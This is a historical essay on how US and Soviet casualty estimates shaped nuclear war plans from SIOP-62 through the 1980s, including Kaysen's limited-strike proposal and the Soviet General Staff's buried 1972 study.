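The planners had a serious reason for wanting 95 percent assurance of destroying the targets that directly threatened the United States. A bomber destroyed on its runway could not bomb an American city, so a second or third weapon aimed at the same target could save American lives, even if it might look wasteful to an outsider.

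Suppose that the aircraft at a Soviet base could kill *L* Americans, and that *q* is the chance that they are still there when the American weapons arrive. If a second weapon raises the chance of destroying the base from *p₁* to *p₂*, the expected number of American lives saved is:

(*p₂* − *p₁*) × *q* × *L*

If, for illustration, *L* is one million and a second weapon raises the chance from 75 to 94 percent, that weapon saves an average of 171,000 lives when *q* is 0.9, but only 19,000 when *q* is 0.1. The argument is therefore strongest for an American first strike and much weaker for retaliation, when most of the aircraft would already have left. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged that Soviet forces might not be on their bases, and that hitting the bases harder would do nothing about aircraft and missiles already launched.

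In a comment on Unredacted's article, Phil Walton, a retired Air Force captain who worked on the Strategic Air Command's war plans computers in the 1970s, defended using several weapons per target. He recalled that fewer than half of the B-52 bombers and early missiles were on alert at any time, so planners had to aim different kinds of weapons from different places at each important target. He dismissed "overkill" as a word used by people who knew little about nuclear planning.

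The Chiefs listed 148 installations as direct nuclear threats to the United States, and the alert force alone had at least a 70 percent chance of destroying each of 136 of them. Burr cites an estimate that the alert force would destroy only 42 percent of Soviet nuclear targets, but that figure covers nearly 1,000 installations, including 369 reserve and lesser airfields. The plan's more serious weakness was that American intelligence had not confirmed the location of any Soviet long-range missiles outside the test ranges, so aiming extra weapons at known targets would not have protected Americans from missiles at unknown sites.

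The defense also does not explain the attacks on cities. The full force would have struck 295 Soviet cities, and the country had only 299 with 50,000 people or more. Acheson asked what would happen if the United States concentrated on Soviet nuclear forces instead. The Chiefs replied that their plan already covered every known part of those forces, so more weapons would add little, and that moving too many weapons away from other targets could leave the Soviet and Chinese war economies able to support further fighting. By their own account, they planned to attack urban industry mainly to cripple the enemy's war effort. They also thought shifting weapons to military targets would reduce the harm to Soviet society by only a relatively small percentage.

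### New guidance and SIOP-63

The Kennedy administration was already trying to change the plan. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, in early February 1961 Kennedy ordered a revision of the government's basic national security policy. In March McNamara told the Joint Chiefs to review how the targeting staff worked.

Ellsberg drafted the Defense Department's new policy. UMass Amherst's *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements, ca. 1961* describes his draft as a radical rebuke of existing procedures. He expected the military to attack the draft, so he wrote a companion paper explaining why the plans had to change. The copies of the draft listed in *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017), a page on his website, are dated May 9. McNamara had sent the Chiefs a draft four days earlier, presumably a version of the same document.

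McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, wanted options to hold some forces back from the first attack, to spare cities and government centers, and to leave out whole countries. In his reply of June 15, Lemnitzer accepted the general aim of more control but warned that a policy of controlled response and pauses for negotiation would "undermine the credibility of our deterrent and increase the risk of defeat". The Chiefs thought that a country under nuclear attack, with its communications in ruins, would need a simple plan. They also doubted that pauses would work unless the enemy adopted a similar policy. Still, they promised to include any feasible new options in the next plan, SIOP-63.

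General Power, the head of the planning staff, told the Chiefs in February and again in June that the old instructions were adequate, according to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). In July he said he could go ahead with them if no new guidance arrived by August 1. The new guidance reached him on October 30.

It divided the targets into three tasks. Task I was an attack on nuclear forces, and Task II added other military targets outside major cities. In both, planners were supposed to limit harm to people and industry. Task III covered military forces in cities, important industries and government centers. The president could combine these tasks in five ways:

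| Option | Tasks carried out | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| I | Task I | American preemption |
| II | Tasks I and II | American preemption |
| III | Task I | Warning of a Soviet attack |
| IV | Tasks I and II | Warning of a Soviet attack |
| V | All three | Warning of a Soviet attack |

Under the new plan, the president could also withhold attacks on China or any of the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe. SIOP-62 had offered some ability to do this, but its guidance had not required it. The president could now, in principle, fight a nuclear war without deliberately attacking Soviet cities, the change Ellsberg and McNamara most wanted.

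Planners were still instructed to favor Option V, the full attack, when they could not satisfy every option. Option III, which would have spared the cities after warning of a Soviet attack, had the lowest priority, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it. The staff had too few missiles to keep any in a protected reserve, and the options depended on communications that might not survive the start of a war. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the staff's former deputy director, preferred to trust commanders in the field to do their best with what they had.

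The planners also kept a 90 percent goal for severe damage to Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other important nuclear targets. They set aside enough weapons for Task III to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. When the plan took effect in August 1962, it included 3,419 weapons, slightly more than the roughly 3,200 that SIOP-62 would have delivered in a preemptive strike. The staff expected 3,711 by December.

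The planners worked to reduce fallout on friendly and neutral countries and on Eastern Europe. For SIOP-62 they had counted only the fallout from the largest weapon at each aim point, but now they had to add up the fallout from several weapons. They chose smaller bombs, raised the height of explosions and changed some of the assigned aircraft and missiles. The calculated radiation still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits in some circumstances. The Chiefs approved the plan anyway in June 1962, asked the staff to keep trying to reduce the fallout, and arranged a review of the limits.

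### Whether the estimate caused the revision

The order of events is strong evidence that the Joint Chiefs' answer did not prompt the new guidance. Ellsberg writes that he drafted the question later in the same month as the guidance, and that he wanted the answer in order to help the guidance succeed. Kennedy and McNamara had ordered their reviews even earlier.

Criticism of the old plan began before Kennedy took office. Besides Kistiakowsky's objections, the Strategic Air Command's historians mention a memo by Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last secretary of defense, calling for further refinement of the plan. They also record that the Army, the Navy and the regional commanders complained about "population casualties" as well as excessive damage. These officers could see that the plan was excessive without an estimate of 600 million deaths.

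The estimate could still have helped the revision by making White House officials more determined, but no known document shows that it did. Ellsberg did not get the advantage he had hoped for, because the Chiefs had a credible answer. They do not mention the estimate in the declassified parts of their June 15 reply to McNamara, which was written after Ellsberg saw the graph. Power, who may never have seen the estimate, held the same opinion of the guidance in July as in February.

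McNamara gave a different reason for the change. In 1962 he told NATO ministers that controlled response offered "hope of minimizing damage" if war came. He reasoned that if the United States spared Soviet cities at first, Soviet leaders would have an incentive to spare American ones. He was mainly concerned with American and allied deaths, and Ellsberg had not asked about deaths from Soviet weapons in either of his questions.

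Power also resisted outside scrutiny of the plan. In August 1961 the Navy sent his staff the results of its own war game of SIOP-62. He complained that civilian organizations had taken part, stopped his staff's manual war games and had the information from them destroyed. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans, but still let commanders test the parts that concerned them.

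According to Burr, nobody in the military or the civilian government was then responsible for deciding how many weapons the plan needed. The planning staff found a use for every weapon that the services provided. The White House could therefore ask the Chiefs how many people the plan would kill, but it had no office responsible for reducing that number.

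## Kennedy's decisions in the Berlin crisis and after, 1961–1963

Only the president could order the war plan carried out, and Kennedy first heard what a nuclear war would do during the Berlin crisis. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". Kennedy wanted to protect West Berlin and avoid a war, and Burr (2001) writes in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that Kennedy understood how grim his military alternatives were. According to The American Prospect (1994), he had also lost confidence in the CIA and the Joint Chiefs after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April.

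### The briefing of July 20, 1961

On July 20, Kennedy and the National Security Council heard the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's annual report. The analysts assumed a Soviet surprise attack in the fall of 1963, beginning with submarine-launched missiles fired at Strategic Air Command bases. According to the National Security Archive, they estimated that the attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright and that dangerous fallout, at its worst, would cover 45 to 71 percent of the nation's homes. Within a month, American retaliation would kill 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. The analysts wrote that the destruction would be so vast as to "practically defy accurate assessment".

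Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called the presentation "an awesome experience". He recalled in his memoirs that a dismayed Kennedy turned to him and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." Kennedy may have said this after the July briefing, but nobody has found a detailed record of that meeting.

Kennedy ordered that the briefing be kept secret, but in November the journalist Fletcher Knebel mentioned it in an article in *Look* magazine. Bundy sent the president a point-by-point rebuttal. The surviving notes are so sketchy that *The American Prospect* later interpreted the briefing as a plan for an American first strike in 1963. Burr disputes this, because the subcommittee analyzed imaginary wars and other officials wrote the real plans.

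The estimate did not lead Kennedy to rule out using nuclear weapons first. He met the Joint Chiefs a week later, after senators had told them they feared that a buildup of conventional forces would make Khrushchev doubt American willingness to use nuclear weapons. According to the record in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, Kennedy said that the ability to use nuclear weapons first, "at a crucial moment before they use them", mattered most in a European war. He asked whether the United States could make that decision without alerting the enemy. His question was consistent with the estimate, since a president who believed that a Soviet surprise attack was coming, and that it would kill 48 million Americans or more, had a strong reason to strike first.

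Some officers thought civilians already worried too much about casualties. In August, advisers to the Joint Chiefs criticized the Pentagon civilians' draft of the basic national security policy for overemphasizing control of the forces and "avoidance of casualties and damage". They warned that such a policy could spread through the government and the people until "the all-important will to win disappears". The surviving records do not show whether McNamara read their paper.

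### The war plan briefing of September 13

The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 on September 13. Their briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), described how planners had narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. The president could order the attack in retaliation or preemptively, but the planners had designed it "for execution as a whole".

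Kennedy could also order the forces not to attack cities directly, but the Chiefs advised against it. About 800 of the plan's roughly 1,000 aim points were military, many of them close to cities, and the Chiefs doubted that Soviet leaders could tell an attack on military targets from a total one. They conceded that sparing the cities would reduce casualties "somewhat". But fallout and nearby explosions would still cause many millions of casualties, so the change had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

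The Chiefs used the expected casualties to defend the plan. Their argument depended on the vagueness of "many millions", which could mean five million people or a hundred million. The declassified text, which omits the charts, gives no figure for either version of the attack. Without both figures, Kennedy could not judge how many lives he would save by leaving out the cities.

They also told him that the damage to the United States would depend most on whether it struck first or retaliated. They expected some Soviet weapons to get through even after an American first strike.

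### Kaysen's smaller attack

Eight days earlier, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Bundy, had finished a study of a different kind of first strike. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), written for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, began with how fighting over access to the city might unfold. American plans called for a series of ground operations, each larger than the last. If Soviet forces defeated all of them, the next step was SIOP-62.

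Kaysen wrote that the alert force would "kill" 37 percent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 percent. In his table, the same percentages are casualties, so the confusion between the two words had already reached the White House. He asked whether this was an appropriate response to the defeat of three divisions on the German border, and added, "Will the President be ready to take it?" He also thought such a large attack would certainly alert the Soviet Union, which would then retaliate against American and European cities.

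He rejected the plan's idea of what it meant to "prevail". By that reasoning, he wrote, the United States would have won if it had lost 30 percent of its people and the Soviet Union and its allies had lost 60 percent. He also distrusted the official calculations, partly because they left out the destruction of American bases before the bombers could take off, and partly because they gave a single result when he thought a range was needed.

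Kaysen proposed attacking only the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. He counted 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases from which they could fly on to America, and 16 aim points at missile sites, or 88 in all. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 for the first wave. About a third of those 62 points, or 21, each lay close enough to another point for one bomber to hit both, so the attack needed:

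62 − 21 = 41 bombers

He planned for 55 planes so that 41 would get through even if a quarter were lost on the way. They would cross the Soviet border at low altitude, at widely separated points, and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes.

If the bombs exploded in the air and none went badly astray, Kaysen expected the first raid to kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its forces and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities would be safe as long as American ones were.

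| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim points | 1,077 | 88, of which 62 in the first wave |
| Aircraft and missiles | About 2,300 | 55 bombers in the first wave |
| Soviet losses | 54 percent of the population (casualties) | 500,000 to 1 million deaths in the first raid |
| American losses | At least 16 million casualties | 5 to 13 million deaths if a few megatons hit cities |

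The last figure in the table is the weak point of the proposal. Kaysen admitted that anything from none of the Soviet force to nearly all of it might survive and hit its targets. Even a few large weapons could practically wipe out New York and Chicago. "In thermonuclear warfare," he wrote, "people are easy to kill." (Bundy later built a broader argument on the effect of one bomb on one city.)

The attack also depended on destroying targets that American intelligence had not found. Kaysen allowed for eight Soviet intercontinental missile sites, but the Air Force could aim at only four. He suggested leaving the shorter-range missiles that threatened Western Europe for a second wave, or deterring their use with a warning. He wanted the Chiefs to estimate deaths in allied countries, but the declassified text of his study contains no such estimate.

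Kaysen was trying to prevent an enormous slaughter, and his plan would have killed about a hundred million fewer people than SIOP-62. That comparison is fair only if the president would otherwise have ordered SIOP-62. Kaysen recognized how much depended on this, and argued that the choice might not be between "go" and "no-go" but "between 'go' and SIOP-62". But a president whose only attack plan was SIOP-62 might well have refused to attack and accepted a defeat in Berlin. For that president, the lower estimate would have made nuclear war easier to choose.

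The small attack could also have grown into the large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the raid killed one million people and had a one-in-ten chance of leading to an attack that killed 100 million. The expected toll would then be 0.9 × 1 million + 0.1 × 100 million, or about 11 million. The less deadly plan would still look better than SIOP-62, but by much less than if only deaths from the first raid were counted.

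### How officials received the proposal

Taylor asked Lemnitzer for the Joint Chiefs' comments and had Major William Smith, an Air Force officer on his staff, summarize the study. Kennedy received the summary on September 19 and that day sent a list of questions for General Power, who still headed both the Strategic Air Command and the planning staff. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, Taylor asked that Power answer them at a meeting with the president the next day. According to Burr, Kennedy wanted to know whether an attack could leave out cities, government centers, China or Eastern Europe. He also asked about a limited first strike, needless duplication and the danger of a false alarm.

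Kaysen had written at length about false alarms. Bombers recalled after six hours in the air would need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. He worried that once the bombers had left, commanders would be reluctant to call any alarm false, because recalling them would leave the country weaker until they were ready to fly again.

The brief record of the September 20 meeting contains few answers. Power doubted the latest intelligence estimate, that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He advised that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice, but he asked how long Soviet crews needed to launch their missiles. A week later, Lemnitzer told him that launching them could take from five minutes to three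 hours, depending on their readiness.

Lemnitzer answered Kaysen's criticisms on October 11. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" and said American forces were too vulnerable to hold back for a more flexible response. He promised some flexibility in SIOP-63. He did not object to striking first, which the existing plan already allowed, but did not offer to prepare Kaysen's smaller strike. Burr concludes that this left Kennedy with no military alternative to the massive attack.

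By then the crisis was easing. Kennedy and Khrushchev had begun a private correspondence, and on October 17 Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Four days later, Gilpatric described American nuclear strength in a public speech and said that any Soviet move that brought it into use would be "an act of self-destruction". Kennedy had approved this threat, though he had questioned the destructiveness of his own war plan within the previous few months.

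Kennedy clearly preferred negotiation, and the estimates may have strengthened that preference. But he did not need Kaysen's or the subcommittee's figures to see that a nuclear war over Berlin would be a disaster, and in the records of these meetings he does not cite a death toll as his reason for holding back.

### McNamara's case against a first-strike force

The Air Force still hoped to build a force that could destroy nearly all Soviet nuclear weapons in a single attack, but by October 1961 McNamara had decided against this. Major Smith reported that McNamara's budget recommendations avoided both a "full first strike capability" and the opposite extreme, a small force that could do little except deter. McNamara thought a full first strike capability was almost certainly infeasible. He opposed the small force because, if deterrence failed, the country would need to attack high-priority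 military targets.

In 1962 he supported this decision with an estimate of American deaths in a war in 1968. As Burr recounts, the estimate was that about 100 surviving Soviet missiles, if fired at cities, could kill roughly 50 million Americans "even with fallout protection". McNamara did not consider this an "acceptable" level of damage.

The estimate was effective partly because Kennedy and McNamara could act on it by declining to buy the additional forces, without rewriting a war plan or overruling General Power's targeting staff. The estimate also showed how hard the first strike would be to improve. The most crowded cities would be the first targets of any surviving missiles, so destroying half of the remaining 100 would probably save far fewer than half of the 50 million people. Kaysen had made the same point about New York and Chicago when arguing for a first strike.

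This is one of the clearest cases of an estimate supporting restraint of forces, though McNamara had reached his conclusion a year before he gave Kennedy the 50 million figure. The restraint was also limited, because he continued to buy large numbers of missiles. By late 1963 he judged the force large enough if it could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy 150 cities and kill 30 percent of the Soviet population. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* gives the equivalent as 68 million deaths. This requirement was an early form of the Assured Destruction standard, which McNamara later lowered. The death toll it required was almost exactly the Soviet toll in the July 1961 briefing, which may have horrified Kennedy.

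Even that requirement could be a reason to limit spending. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, questioned the need for more than 950 Minuteman missiles because he thought the forces already approved nearly met the requirement. He proposed changes that would save $571 million in the 1965 budget.

### The stalemate of 1963

For the subcommittee's 1962 report, analysts imagined a North Vietnamese invasion of South Vietnam and Laos in 1965 that grew into a general war. They examined a Soviet first strike and an American one. In both cases, the war began with counterforce attacks, aimed at the other side's nuclear weapons, and ended with massive attacks on cities and industry. Millions died on both sides. The National Security Archive reports that the analysts still found the "net balance" in America's favor in both cases.

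A year later, the subcommittee's view had changed. It studied several hypothetical wars set between 1964 and 1968 and concluded that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could come out of a full exchange without "very severe damage and high casualties", even if the United States struck first. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, presented the results to Kennedy on September 12, 1963. Bundy had already given the president the main conclusions and some questions to ask. At the meeting, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage.

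| Report | Imagined war | American deaths | Analysts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million within a year | Balance favors the United States |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 to 71 million outright | Partly secret |
| 1962 | Two wars in 1965, one started by each side | Millions | Balance favors the United States |
| 1963 | Several wars, 1964 to 1968 | Not given in the published conclusions | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

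In 1958 the analysts had already predicted 50 million American deaths and still thought the United States would come out ahead. The important change by 1963 was that striking first would no longer protect the country, because more Soviet missiles would survive.

The effect of that change is easiest to see from the point of view of a president who cares only about American lives. Let *F* be the number of Americans who would die if the United States struck first, *S* the number if the Soviet Union did, and *q* the chance that a Soviet attack is really coming. Waiting costs *qS* lives on average and striking costs *F*, so striking first saves American lives only if:

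*q* > *F* / *S*

If *F* is 13 million, Kaysen's upper figure, and *S* is 60 million, near the middle of the July 1961 range, the president would have to be more than 22 percent sure that an attack was coming. For 1968, McNamara's 50 million for *F* and the 91 million that a later interagency report gave for a Soviet first strike raise the threshold to 55 percent. These figures come from different studies and are only illustrative. As *F* approaches *S*, even a president who is nearly certain of an attack gains nothing by striking first.

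Soviet deaths do not appear in the formula and hardly appear in McNamara's argument to Kennedy. The estimates of those deaths also changed very little. The interagency report estimated that American retaliation against Soviet cities would kill 77 million people in 1964 and 81 million in 1967. If the number of Soviet deaths had made a first strike unattractive, it should have done so years earlier.

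The growth of Soviet forces was therefore the main restraint. Some officials had also foreseen the stalemate before the 1963 report. The phrase "nuclear stalemate" appeared in an early 1961 study of strategic weapons on which McNamara was briefed, according to the State Department. The estimates still mattered, because a missile count alone does not show how many missiles would survive an attack or what they could do to American cities. The analysts estimated how many Americans those missiles could kill, and a president could act on that figure more easily.

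Officials disagreed about whether the stalemate made the world safe. General Johnson thought that nuclear war was now impossible "if rational men control governments". Rusk replied that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one might be tempted to push the other too far.

The SIOP kept its option to strike first if the United States received warning of an imminent Soviet attack. Kennedy was assassinated ten weeks after the briefing, so nobody can know whether he would have tried to remove that option.

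### The end of the evaluations

The subcommittee produced no more annual estimates after 1963. The National Security Archive suggests that policymakers may have lost interest because the results were equally terrible each year. Instead, policymakers asked the staff to study how to manage a crisis or end a war. In November 1963 the staff considered whether the United States could fight a nuclear war in a "discriminating manner" and stop it on acceptable terms. William Smith, by then a colonel, warned Taylor that some readers might object that the study "makes the unreal seem possible". The same objection applies to Kaysen's proposal, which Smith had summarized two years earlier.

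The subcommittee's final report, in 1964, concerned a military crisis in Western Europe. James Goodby, a staff member, recalled fifty years later that it identified problems with the allied defense of West Germany that McNamara's planners were not considering. It implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder, and probably more expensive for the allies, than McNamara had claimed. According to Goodby, McNamara became "visibly angry" during the briefing and the next day proposed abolishing the subcommittee.

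McNamara gave President Johnson a different reason, writing that other Pentagon offices already did the same work better and that the annual studies, valuable in 1958, now contributed little. Goodby thought McNamara resented a staff that gave the military its own channel to the White House. Either way, the quarrel was about conventional defense and control of advice, and there is no sign that McNamara wanted to suppress the death estimates. Johnson agreed, and by early 1965 the National Security Council no longer had a staff to estimate for the president how many people would die on both sides.

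## The Soviet study of 1972 that was buried

The Soviet General Staff, which planned the country's wars, also estimated how many people a nuclear war would kill. Almost all of its records from after 1963 remain closed, so historians rely largely on interviews that John Hines, an American analyst and former Army officer, held with former Soviet officers and officials in the early 1990s. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull collected these interviews for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). The most detailed account comes from General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret three-volume manual on strategy.

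### The exercise

In September 1992 Danilevich told Hines that the General Staff had held three exercises in the early 1970s to study a war that began with an American nuclear attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, and Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, attended the last one, in 1972. The staff used a computer model in which the United States fired 70 percent of its strategic arsenal. The simulated attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens, destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry, and reduced the armed forces to a thousandth of their former strength. Radiation in the European part of the country reached 3,000 roentgens, or roughly 3,000 rads.

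Brezhnev and Kosygin "were visibly terrified by what they heard". The staff had scheduled three launches of real missiles with dummy warheads, and gave Brezhnev a button to push at the right moment. Danilevich, standing beside Grechko, saw that Brezhnev was pale and his hand trembled. Brezhnev asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely just an exercise.

The death toll, about a third of the Soviet population, is believable because it is very close to the 81 million deaths that American officials expected their own retaliation to cause in 1967. The radiation figure is harder to accept. It is more than six times the dose that official American estimates assumed would kill half of those exposed. Most Soviet citizens lived in the European part of the country, so if that whole region had received 3,000 roentgens, far more than 80 million people should have died, unless nearly everyone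 had good shelter. Perhaps 3,000 was the peak, since Danilevich gave a range of 400 to 3,000 when he retold the story in December 1992.

In that second version, he named Nikolai Podgornyi, the head of state, instead of Kosygin, and listed losses of ships, aircraft and troops but no civilian deaths. These differences may mean little, since the first version comes from a tape and the second is Hines's summary. But in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Hines adds that Brezhnev was perspiring, a detail that does not appear in the published interview.

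The result should not have surprised Grechko. He was at a Defense Ministry council meeting in June 1968 where, Hines reports, Iurii Mozzhorin, the head of the leading Soviet missile research institute, presented modeling that showed the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war, whether it struck first or second. Brezhnev's fear may also have predated the briefing. In 1990 Danilevich had described him as trembling in exercises whenever he had to make a decision about nuclear weapons.

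### What the General Staff did with the results

Danilevich wrote the study's summary. He said the General Staff never circulated it because it seemed too damaging to morale and resolve, and that "all of the results from this study were buried".

For later studies, analysts added coefficients to the models that lowered the predicted destruction. They assumed that a certain percentage of American warheads would fail to explode or would miss, and that fewer would explode at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. A few such assumptions can change a result a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with 1,000 warheads that all work, 80 percent of them exploding on the ground. That makes 800 ground bursts on target. If 20 percent of the warheads now fail, 20 percent of the rest miss, and only half of the remainder explode on the ground, the number becomes:

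1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 320

The number of ground bursts on target has fallen by 60 percent, although the American arsenal is the same size.

None of these assumptions is absurd, since weapons do fail and American planners allowed for failures by assigning two or three weapons to one target. Danilevich complained that the analysts chose the coefficients for their effect on the answer. He said the new results made nuclear war look more acceptable and increased the willingness to fight one, and that this attitude lasted until the early or mid-1980s. He did not give the coefficients' values or say who ordered them, so nobody can check how far they departed from honest estimates of reliability.

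Danilevich also said that the 1972 results encouraged planning for a first strike. The model had shown that the Soviet Union would suffer terribly if it waited to be hit. "From then on", he said, planners put as many weapons as possible into a first strike, because the side that struck first would win. This is the opposite of restraint, and it follows the same logic as General Power's advice to Kennedy in 1961.

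But Danilevich contradicted himself on this point. In December 1992 he said the General Staff had never seriously thought of striking the United States first, except in theory. Hines concludes that political leaders began to move away from preemption in the early 1970s, while the military kept it as an option. He traces part of that move to a July 1969 meeting of the Defense Council, the leadership's military committee. The 1972 estimate therefore cannot have started the move, though it may have given the politicians another reason to continue.

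### Leaders who stopped asking

According to Danilevich, the political leaders took no part in such exercises after 1972 and never really asked what the nuclear planners were doing. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he left the decisions to the defense minister and let the ministry decide what forces it needed. Hines and colleagues summarize Danilevich as saying in a 1990 interview that officials deciding what weapons to build gave "no consideration" to the consequences of using them.

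Under Khrushchev, only 200 to 250 Soviet missiles could reach the United States, and planners aimed them at the biggest cities. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, there were about 12,000 strategic warheads, and planners had assigned some to towns of 50,000 people or fewer.

If Danilevich is right, the estimate frightened Brezhnev, the one man who could have ordered a less deadly plan, and he responded by avoiding the subject. But his absence may have other explanations. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that his health was failing from the early 1970s and that he had a massive stroke in January 1976.

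The buildup had other causes. Danilevich said the Soviet Union resumed building in 1975 and 1976 mainly to get ahead of the United States. Hines puts more weight on the arms industry, which produced missiles the armed forces had not requested. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, did not fully accept this explanation. Whatever the main cause, estimates of deaths did not slow weapons production in these years.

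### Tsygichko's studies

In 1971 and 1972 the General Staff studied how a global nuclear war would affect the climate and spread contamination, according to Vitalii Tsygichko, a colonel who ran the computer modeling of war in Europe at a military research institute from 1967 to 1977. He told Hines in December 1990 that the study found such a war would seriously harm the Soviet Union and the whole northern hemisphere. Western scientists published their work on nuclear winter more than a decade after the study. Tsygichko said analysts summarized the findings in a memo to the Defense Ministry and the party's Central Committee, which ignored it.

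Tsygichko's own institute then modeled a Soviet attack on every NATO airfield. The prevailing winds in Europe blow east, so the fallout would have drifted over the Soviet Union's troops, allies and western regions. The General Staff's operations directorate spent another six months checking the model and confirmed the result. In 1973 Tsygichko briefed Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the chief of the General Staff, who told him to change the conclusions or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his job, but the General Staff classified the findings so highly that hardly anyone could read them.

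As a result, the field commanders never learned what the analysts knew. Their exercise maps showed fallout in balloon shapes that an army could drive around. In another test, analysts tried to find out how many nuclear weapons the two sides could use in one sector of the front without stopping the Soviet advance. They started with 20 percent of the weapons available there and gradually reduced the share. Even at 2 percent, all movement stopped for two days while the surviving commanders worked out what they had left.

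General Makhmut Gareev, who supervised training, disputed these findings. His own calculations showed losses small enough for the troops to continue after each round of strikes. Some of what Tsygichko remembers as suppression may have been disagreement about a model. Such a disagreement would not explain Kulikov's ultimatum, though, and Tsygichko was certain that Kulikov knew the findings were correct.

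Tsygichko thought the generals had practical reasons to reject the findings. If they admitted that nobody could win a nuclear war, they would contradict Marxist-Leninist doctrine and weaken the case for military spending, and thousands of officers could lose their posts. The generals neglected even findings that did not threaten doctrine. Medical studies in the 1970s predicted huge numbers of wounded in Central Europe and far too few doctors and mobile hospitals. According to Tsygichko, the General Staff did not correct the shortage because it was less interested in field medicine than in weapons.

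Tsygichko's testimony supports Danilevich's claim that the General Staff hid unwelcome results, but it concerns different studies and does not confirm the scene with the button. The two men were also not fully independent witnesses, because Tsygichko had worked under Danilevich's guidance in the early 1970s and had a very high opinion of him. After the Soviet collapse, both had reason to present themselves as the people who had understood the danger. But Danilevich also admitted, less flatteringly, that he knew his own summary had disappeared and that the later models were misleading, and that he stayed on the General Staff for another 18 years.

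Other evidence counts against one of his claims to Hines, that there had been great tension in 1983 but never a "war scare" in the General Staff. He also suggested that the KGB had exaggerated the danger. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war reached both the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and the General Staff that autumn. He may have meant only that his colleagues did not expect an immediate attack, but he habitually described the General Staff as calmer and better informed than everyone around it.

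### Fallout and the change of the 1980s

Danilevich said that planners in the 1960s intended about 80 percent of their explosions to be ground bursts because they wanted to contaminate American territory. They had too few missiles to destroy the United States by blast alone. Nobody had studied whether the fallout would come back to the Soviet Union.

Later work showed that contamination could travel much farther than forecast, and in different directions. The planners reduced the share of ground bursts, and in exercises with limited strikes they generally used air bursts. This is the best evidence in the interviews that estimates of harm made a Soviet plan less deadly. But the larger arsenal also made the change easier, because once planners had enough warheads to target small towns, they no longer needed fallout to kill people there.

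By 1981, Danilevich said, the General Staff had firmly concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and would hinder its own military operations. Officers came to believe that the ecological damage from a large Soviet attack would destroy the Soviet Union even if nobody fired back. Most distrusted the forecasts of nuclear winter, though many believed them. In one interview Danilevich said that the General Staff accepted the possibility of surviving a war until the early 1980s, but in another he said that by the 1970s it saw "no chance in hell".

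Danilevich said the new view influenced strategy, then policy, and finally the agreements with the United States. He said the generals had strongly opposed the concessions in the arms treaties but saw that refusing them "would not solve the main problem". The dates fit this account poorly, because he included the first two strategic arms agreements, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and 1979, before the change he described. Only the last, START, came afterwards, and by then Gorbachev had political and economic reasons to want it. Danilevich himself complained that politicians cared more about better relations with the West than about the General Staff's calculations.

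The officers looked for ways to use fewer nuclear weapons without causing global ecological damage, rather than concluding that the weapons were useless. Danilevich described one option with only eight missiles, six aimed at Europe and two at the United States. Like Kaysen's plan of 1961, it would have killed far fewer people than a full attack if the war had stopped there, but most of the officers involved had no idea whether it would.

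### The briefing for Castro

Danilevich also told Hines that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, pressed Moscow in the early 1980s to take a tougher line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained to Castro the ecological consequences for Cuba of a Soviet attack on the United States. Danilevich said this "changed Castro's positions considerably".

If the story is true, it is a rare case of a leader who favored a nuclear attack before hearing an estimate and turned against it afterwards. But Danilevich is the only source for it, and he did not say who gave the briefing or whether he was present. Burr and Savranskaya repeat the story and cite only him.

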